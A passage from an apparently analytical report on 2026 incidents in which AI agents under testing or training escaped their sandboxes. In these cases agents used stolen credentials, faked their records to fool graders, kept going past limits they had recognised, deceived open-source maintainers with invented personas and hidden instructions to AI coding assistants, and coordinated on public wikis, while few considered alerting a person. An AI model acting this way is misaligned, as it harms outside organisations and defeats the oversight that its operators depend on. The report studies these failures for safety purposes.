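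OpenAI gives a simpler motive, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and its findings suggest that the motives were mixed. METR found that 97 of the agents showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The two accounts are compatible, but METR's better explains why agents that had already worked out the answers kept going.

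The percentages are less reliable than they look. METR had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so its staff had AI agents do most of the reading and did not check this classification in detail. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

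Some of the records were also partly false, because the agents had developed a way to make a record show a command or result different from the real one. METR found signs of this in about 7 per cent of the records, and all the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests. In their written reasoning, the agents aimed these efforts at the automated grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of plans to hide anything from people, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

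### Doubts that changed little

The agents' written reasoning contradicts a late July report in Fortune (2026), published before METR's findings, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," where "HF" means Hugging Face. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was a proper part of its task.

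A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another worried about its power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and did not use that power, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board about emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset, but dropped the plan after a fourth vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security).

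More often, agents noted a problem and carried on. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent tried. Some reasoned that alerting someone was not their job, or that they had no way to contact anyone. Others raised their concerns on the message board used by the agents carrying out the attack.

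Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. For example, it sometimes used a setting that simulates a command without running it. This is consistent with METR's findings, because an intruder can take care not to damage a system while knowing that it has no permission to be there.

Many of the agents recognised the boundary, but their recognition was a weak safeguard once the task seemed impossible and other agents were already taking part.

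### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise in its security data, and this system connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Most of the activity had taken place over a weekend. As one of its repairs, the company changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

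Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. It had correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, and suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. It did not mention that the agents might have come from another company's safety test. Its detection system did not depend on knowing the agents' origin, because it looked for unusual activity on Hugging Face's own machines.

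According to the disclosure, the intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. According to a later statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content involved consisted of five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read concerned search queries. OpenAI's later report describes a more serious loss for Hugging Face itself, including the four private code repositories and a wide range of credentials.

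On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In an accompanying replay, it counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The count begins while the agents were still confined to a third party's sandbox, which probably explains why Hugging Face's date for the start of the attack is two days before OpenAI's date for the first compromise of Hugging Face's machines. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed. A person might well have given up after thousands of failures, but the agents could replace each failed approach within moments.

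Hugging Face needed AI to analyze so many actions. It first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The records contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model itself also meant that it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the records to an outside provider.

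The designers of those safeguards presumably expected malicious code to come from attackers. A victim sends the same code to defend against an attack, and a classifier that receives only the text has little evidence to distinguish the two. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the agents that carried out the attack, so in this incident such safeguards hindered only the defender.

ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, used the episode to argue that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Its advice is good for a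 company with the necessary hardware and staff, but less useful for a small one.

### How two investigations became one

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. Its own agents had taken over the rebuilt package server on 13 July and were still active. On 19 July they broke out into the underlying machines and gained control of a larger part of the research environment. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found a secret key that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to make themselves administrators.

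A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. A safeguard is not fully independent of the system it watches if its credentials are stored there, and a more capable or more deceptive group of agents might have tried to switch the monitoring tool off.

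OpenAI still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

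Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI did. If the agents had been more careful about whose credentials they used and where they stored them, tracing the intrusion to OpenAI might have taken longer.

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. One difference is that Morris deliberately sent his program to other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to Hugging Face. Both Morris and OpenAI had taken precautions against a danger they recognised and had misjudged how their creations would behave, but OpenAI also had warnings that Morris did not.

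### What OpenAI already knew on 7 July

All four of the assumptions behind the environment had failed before the evaluations resumed.

| Assumption | When it failed | Evidence inside OpenAI by 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate sandboxes cannot talk to each other | 12 and 13 May | A team saw the message board around 26 May, and responders saw it on 27 June |
| The package server only delivers packages | 20 April, when an agent stored a file; 26 May, when agents reached the internet | A team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, and responders found the server taken over on 5 July |
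| Every task has a solution | 8 May at the latest | Staff knew that some training tasks were faulty and tried to repair them |
| An alert will lead someone to stop the run | 27 June | On-call staff had let the run continue, and the server failed a week later |

The evidence was weakest for the third assumption. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, but an unsolved task may be hard rather than impossible. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent were impossible. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the staff who restarted the evaluation had considered this estimate.

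The evidence was strong for the first two assumptions. In early May, OpenAI could fairly say that it had not imagined agents leaving each other notes on a package server. By July, the company as a whole could no longer say this, because some of its employees had watched it happen. The flaw that the agents used to get out after the repair was new, so OpenAI could not have blocked it specifically. But even without knowing about that flaw, OpenAI could have seen that agents were treating the server as a way out, and that a fresh copy of the same software might have other weaknesses.

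OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Such signals are harder to pick out at the time from the mass of activity in a large research environment, but that is a weaker excuse for 27 June, when responders had already identified the right ones.

Only the first few weeks of the case therefore support the claim that safeguards protect against foreseen dangers. After that, the main problem was that some employees knew of a danger but the evaluation's threat model had not changed to reflect it.

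### What the accounts leave out

OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the board in May or say whether that team told anyone. It also does not explain why the people leading the July response did not know about something responders had recorded the week before. The company says it is reviewing these processes separately.

METR could not fill these gaps because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. METR saw only one record from before the server was rebuilt. It did not examine the training incidents in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response. To protect commercial information, OpenAI also withheld some figures, including the exact number of agents it launched and the size of their budgets. METR says these omissions did not affect its conclusions, but without the number of agents, outsiders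 cannot calculate what share of them joined the attack.

In an update on 29 July, OpenAI said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and to other organisations. CrowdStrike's findings appear only in OpenAI's own report. In that report, OpenAI withholds the name of one affected service, where agents used a customer's account to store stolen credentials and attack files, and says it found no evidence of wider harm to the service. OpenAI's table of key events omits the sudden halt on 12 July, which removed the attack's main coordinators.

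## Case reports: tests that were believed to be offline

OpenAI's agents had to use a software flaw to reach Hugging Face, but in Irregular's exercises the internet connection was already open. The four developers involved thought the exercises were offline, and Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that their models were told this in the instructions.

### One tester for four developers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv company. According to ComplexDiscovery, it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Irregular's August 2026 blog post *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a developer releases a model.

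One exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a live production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that invented names do not belong to real businesses, but they missed a little-known website whose address matched this name.

The two mistakes together led models to a real company. The shared name would have done no harm if the exercise had been offline, because no model could have reached the real site. Even with access to the open internet, a model would have had less reason to attack that particular business if the name had been unique.

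It is still unclear why the connection was open. In its July account, Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration. These explanations differ slightly, since a misunderstanding could mean that one side expected internet access. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that access was unintentional. But a source told Sabin that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically used the internet. Irregular considers controlled access essential for some realistic tests, because real attackers go online. When some tests need a connection and others must not have one, people can easily make different assumptions about a particular test.

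### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real business, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. Anthropic described one run in detail in September. The model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real business's website.

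The model wrote in its reasoning that the website and the users in its database were real. It continued because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise, which it took to mean that the site was part of the exercise. It downloaded the users' email addresses, obtained chat histories and deleted an account. The attack ended when the site stopped responding.

Three other runs led to the same company. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data, the most serious effect Anthropic had found by July. In every run the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

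The site also held traces of other intruders, including an account whose address contained "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them. Late in its run, Opus 4.7 raised the possibility that the exercise's creator had added one of the users as the flag. Earlier break-ins may therefore have made the real site look more like part of a game.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

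In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but is not sure. The plan would have been reasonable inside a sealed simulation, but the model was using the real PyPI, so it put anyone who installed the package at risk.

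To publish, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and most email providers it tried required a phone number. It spent most of its run trying to meet these requirements, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. After well over a thousand actions, it registered and published.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model had no information about the company when it published the package. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

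Early in the run, the model recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of websites it visited, although they were genuine, and it took the computers' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends before people use it, so the true date can look invented. When the security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

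Anthropic thinks a person who put this much effort into opening an account would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. By September, the company had concluded that the model's reading of the evidence was biased as well as mistaken.

### Two targets that disappeared

The third July case involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Someone had configured the model's target machine to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down while the model was still working on it. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the internet. It ran a long series of tests to find out whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica.

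The model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. It mistook unrelated organisations' machines near its original target for those of other competitors in the exercise. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the July search had missed. It dates from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model determined that the task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command provided for that purpose. The command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to end the task seven more times.

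With no way to quit, it explored its surroundings and got out by the same route the internal research model later used. It entered a third party's machine, found a password there and made itself an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its budget.

This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages and considered in only 1 per cent that they might belong to someone unrelated.

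In three of Anthropic's four cases, the models turned to outside systems after failing to solve the task or losing the target. OpenAI's agents had also looked for help when they thought their ExploitGym tasks were impossible. A command that let the January model quit might have prevented that incident, even if nobody had discovered that the connection was open.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own case with Irregular on 4 August, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Its model had also received the exercise with the shared name and a statement that it had no internet access. The model mistook the real website for the simulated one, exploited a basic weakness, found credentials, and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

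Meta confirmed a case the next day. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta did not specify which model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a source who identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and said that it had changed the other company's internal systems. In its statement, Meta did not explain what the model believed about its target or what made it stop.

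On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about its sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. The authorisation question is particularly apt because, although Irregular ran the sandbox, Meta could decide whether to hand over a model without its safeguards.

Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, but Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials exposed in a public repository to enter the other two. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that the model thought the websites were part of the test and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped" (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during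 Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Google had informed the three businesses and federal authorities but at first decided not to tell the public, saying the model had done no damage. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that the company compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them. The comparison is generous, because companies that offer bounties invite researchers to test their systems and set rules for the tests, and nothing suggests that these three had invited such testing. Google did not disclose which version of the model was involved.

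### Irregular's explanation

In its blog post, Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says that the customers' disclosures all concern the same issue. The company reports that the great majority of runs stayed inside the simulation and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

The explanation fits the exercise with the shared name, which affected models from at least two developers. It does not fit all of Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic says each incident involved a different scenario. The routes to the internet also differed. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, while Mythos 5 found credentials in its exercise that gave it access. An unintended path to the internet is a common feature of these cases, and correcting one company name would not have closed it.

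Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could break into it easily. This is a fair point about hacking skill but a weaker one about behaviour, because a model that can break into a poorly protected site can still refrain from doing so.

The company's account of why nobody noticed is more convincing. A hacking exercise is full of activity that looks like an attack, so a monitor can detect the dangerous actions only if it can distinguish the machines in the exercise from those outside it. Irregular says that existing tools do this poorly, and that there are too many records for manual review to be enough.

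Irregular promised a white paper on running such evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. As of early December 2026, Irregular does not appear to have published the paper. Its blog post is therefore the fullest public account from the company that ran the tests, but it gives few technical details about how the connection was left open or who should have checked it.

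### How a false sentence replaced a check

All four of Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no internet access. Someone who writes such a sentence is describing the network, and the description has no effect on the network itself. The risk in a test that is supposed to be offline is

P(harm) = P(open) × P(harm | open),

where P(open) is the chance that the connection is open by mistake and P(harm | open) is the chance that the model then does harm. A check before the run can lower the first factor. The sentence leaves the first factor unchanged and may raise the second, because it gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

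If a test has no internet access, every machine the model can reach must belong to the exercise. That reasoning is valid, but these tests did have internet access, so the conclusion was false. Mythos 5 and the internal research model concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but thought it was allowed to attack it. A statement that the test is offline can support either mistake, since organisers could have connected a real company to an otherwise closed network.

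A single clue may not be enough to correct a model's mistaken belief that its test is offline. Suppose the model is 99.9 per cent sure, then sees something 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the test is offline fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the model should still be about 91 per cent sure. After a second, independent clue of the same strength, it should be only about 9 per cent sure.

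These numbers are illustrative, and real clues may be much weaker because designers try to make their exercises look genuine. But Mythos 5 met many clues between reaching the internet, by about its 30th action, and publishing its package, at about its 1,400th. The false sentence explains well why the model first believed that the internet was simulated, but it doesn't adequately explain why the model never seriously reconsidered.

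The prompts also omitted a default-deny rule, which would have helped even with the connection open. Irregular says its instructions gave the internal addresses where models should find their target, but Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. A model could therefore know its target's address without knowing which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

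Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody makes a mistake with the network, the claim that the model has no access becomes false, but the instruction still applies and gives the model a reason to stop if it discovers a connection. The instruction only works if the model obeys it, so it cannot replace checking the network.

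### Anthropic's single layer

In the same August post, Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It says it also needed explicit boundaries in the prompt, a procedure for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

The existing prompt could not serve as a second layer because its writers based it on what they believed about the configuration, so whenever the configuration was wrong, the prompt was wrong too. In the beta-factor model, this is the case where β equals one.

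In April, Anthropic had already begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security, which included setting its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. The company says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The default block applied only to Anthropic's machines, so it could not stop a connection in Irregular's environment.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, explains why an ordinary contract might not have helped. Customers of a penetration test usually specify the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping. Those terms depend on the test environment working as both parties think it does, so a test with a correctly defined scope can still run on the wrong network.

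Anthropic values outside testers because they offer more varied exercises than it could build alone and judge its models independently. But when several developers use the same tester, one weakness can cause failures for all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain. This describes the shared cause well but doesn't explain why models that got out through similar openings behaved differently.

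### Comparing the models

In July, Anthropic compared the three models it had identified by then. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

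The warning was justified because the models had different tasks and saw different evidence. Opus 4.7 found a company with the name it was looking for, whereas the internal research model found one with no apparent connection to its task, so the internal model would have had more reason to stop even if the two had been equally cautious. Anthropic also expects the internal model to be about as capable as Mythos 5, so a difference in ability is not a good explanation for their different behavior. When Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model usually continued.

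The January incident further complicates the pattern, because the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times even though it was older than the other three models. It then broke into a stranger's machine and barely considered whose it was, so its attempts to quit do not make it the safest of the four.

Gemini looks best if Google's description is accurate, since it stopped in all three cases. But stopping after entering a system is still worse than staying out. Google has given only a brief description, while Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least one of Anthropic's accounts against what the model wrote and did.

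Case reports like these also leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose one model breaks into a system once in 10,000 runs and never stops, while another breaks in ten times in the same number of runs and always stops halfway. The second would look better in a collection of incident reports, even though it broke into ten times as many systems.

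## Case reports: agents that were given internet access and used it in unforeseen ways

Irregular's customers believed their models were offline. In other cases from 2026, the people running the agents had deliberately connected them to the internet, usually so the agents could download tools or look up facts. One agent used the connection to press software maintainers to accept malicious code, many left each other test answers on a German website, one got into an Australian government server, and one sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

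### Invented colleagues on GitHub

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI did 122 runs with seven models to compare two cyber ranges. It later catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the 19 belong to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, for words related to its exercise. It found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task, and proposed a change to it containing malicious code. The change needed approval from one of the project's maintainers to take effect, so the agent looked up who they were, invented several people and used them to argue for approval.

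According to AISI's technical paper, the agent emailed both maintainers under false names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a supposedly independent review, waiting a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated. The maintainer still refused the change. The sequence lasted about a day and a half.

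An agent that believed everyone it met was a character in an exercise might still deceive them as part of the exercise, so the cover-up does not prove that this agent knew its victims were real. AISI calls the evidence on that question mixed.

AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it started, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and AISI had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. An agent that used an ordinary connection to GitHub might well have continued for longer.

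AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful. For example, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to. On an everyday computer, the agent could have reached much more.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, which later agents found and used. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. Because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, the nine Mythos 5 runs may represent fewer than nine separate decisions to go beyond the task. If the runs had been independent, luck would be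 an unlikely explanation for such a large gap between the models.

### A judgement that went out of date

AISI attributes the behavior partly to the agent's persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to reach a difficult objective, and some of them involved deceiving people. The exercise was also harder than AISI intended, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, since the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had all the information it needed.

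AISI had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders or to avoid manipulating people. AISI says it was previously unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The central cause was the open internet access, which AISI had accepted for weaker models and had not reconsidered in time. If those earlier models had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing their access in any one run, a series of 122 runs would have had about a 1.2 per cent chance of producing any misuse, and evaluators could have kept a clean record for years. In July, there was misuse in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the judgement made for weaker models did understate the risk in July. A clean record with one model is weak evidence about the next. The set A of situations in which a safety claim holds depends partly on what the model can and will do, so a new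 model can take a test outside A even if the sandbox has not changed.

If the permission had expired with each new model, someone would have had to review it again. AISI already had finer network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, and it has since said that evaluators will have to justify internet access each time.

Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. Given the open network and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI replies in effect that both settings were common in the field and that it had not expected behaviour this extensive or severe. AISI could have let agents download from GitHub and blocked them from posting there without predicting the fake reviewer, which few people would have foreseen.

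### Test answers on a dormant wiki

In May and June, OpenAI was training agents to answer difficult research questions by searching the web. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the agents could scan websites but had no permission to post anything. They posted thousands of messages anyway.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, all outsiders, went looking for traces of AI agents online. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. Their main find was DSEWiki, a disused German wiki (a website that its readers can edit) for software developers, which had few readers left.

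Willison (2026) gives a timeline of the incident in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began leaving lists of links on the German one on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Three days into that week, they noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

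Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down in June, but the training job may simply have finished. A deliberate shutdown would mean that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki more than two months before the public did. Reuters' sources, whom Willison quotes, said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki some weeks before the report appeared.

The agents' messages suggest that each task had a time limit and that they left answers to help others finish in time. Fortune (2026) describes the site as a place for sharing tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's evaluations. The agents also discussed how to get around the restrictions on posting and, according to TagTeam's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, how to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports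 that OpenAI at first disputed that any of this was hacking. That objection has some merit for most of the edits, because they were made on pages that anyone may edit, but less for the plans to impersonate moderators.

### Why reading was not just reading

Web standards distinguish requests that fetch a page from requests that change one, and OpenAI's filter relied mainly on this distinction. But websites do not have to follow the standards, and some old wiki software will change a page in response to a request that looks like reading. The filter's designers appear to have assumed that a request to read a site does not change it, which is true of most of the web.

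One reader of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gave the neater example of a website that publishes a log of its visitors' requests. Every visitor changes a public page just by viewing the site, and a second visitor can read the change. This is Lampson's confinement problem with a public website in place of the computer that two programs share. An agent needs to find only one site with a quirk like this, and the number of such sites is unknown.

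Another reader pointed out that agents can read web pages without being able to write to the web if the operator downloads a large collection of pages in advance and serves them from its own disk. The agents' requests then never leave the operator's machine.

It is less clear how so many agents in separate sandboxes chose the same forgotten site. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that later agents had already learned where to look. Or the agents may have arrived at it independently. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of software might accept such edits, its suggestions led them to the type of wiki the agents had used. If two unrelated models can come up with the same software, many copies of one model surely could without exchanging messages. Both explanations may be partly right.

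### How far the trail leads

The evidence that these agents belonged to OpenAI was strong even before the company commented. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* lists account names such as "OpenAIResearcher", related traffic from a service that fetches pages for ChatGPT, and visits from internet addresses associated with the company. About 98.5 per cent of the suspected edits came from Microsoft's cloud. Any one of these would be weak evidence, since anybody can choose a name or rent a Microsoft server, but faking all of them would take some effort. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said that its practices for disclosing such behaviour needed to expand.

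The evidence for other sites is much more uneven. Fortune (2026) reported that further finds pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. Volunteers soon listed at least 14 sites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, that much of the work lacks independent confirmation, and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to any company.

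Even for the German wiki, outsiders can see only what the agents posted. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 suspected edits under 3,700 self-assigned names, but one agent can use several names, and an agent that only read the board left no message. Determining how many agents took part, what share of the training run they represented, and whether the shared answers improved their scores would require OpenAI's internal records.

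Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 472* that agents which create their own channels could more easily form groups and develop aims their developers do not share. The wiki supports the claim about groups better than the claim about aims, because its messages were largely about finishing assigned questions on time, which was the aim OpenAI had given the agents.

### Taken for spammers

Like the German moderator, the maintainers of a much busier site treated the agents as spammers. In May, RubyGems, the public library from which programmers install Ruby software, suspended new registrations. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Maciej Mensfeld of Mend.io, a company that helps secure RubyGems, who called the incident a major malicious attack involving hundreds of packages, some carrying exploits. Nobody knew at the time who was behind it. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account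 sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) reports the view of Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, that newly created accounts were running a coordinated spam campaign. RubyGems announced on 13 May that it had stopped the attack.

In September, three of the four researchers who had exposed the wiki posts reported that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Willison called their report a bombshell. OpenAI has confirmed its part in the German case, but this attribution comes from outsiders who started with traces on public sites, so it deserves a little more caution.

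When the moderator and the Ruby maintainers considered who might abuse their sites, neither had an AI developer's training run in mind. This mattered less than one might expect, because deleting junk pages and closing registration work against junk from any source, just as Hugging Face's detection system worked without identifying the intruder. The defenders spent their time on the clean-up, and new users could not open accounts while registration was closed. But a correct diagnosis might have led someone to contact OpenAI in May, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

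The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reviewed its own records after the September reports. In an October statement that Willison quotes, it confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited some of its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool it hosts, and generated heavy traffic. The edits were on Wikipedia's practice pages and apparently began on 12 May, one day after the first test edits that the outside researchers had found. Also on 12 May, an agent inside OpenAI left its first request for help on the package server.

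The traffic included hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that answers questions from Wikimedia's database. Anyone may send such queries, and each one is harmless, so an operator reviewing them individually would have found nothing to object to. Limits on an agent's use of a site therefore have to cover the amount of activity as well as the type.

### A question about medical spending

The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal also started with a research question. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, it had to find information about public spending on medicine. The portal, run by the agency Services Australia, publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A research assistant given the same question would very likely have gone to the same site.

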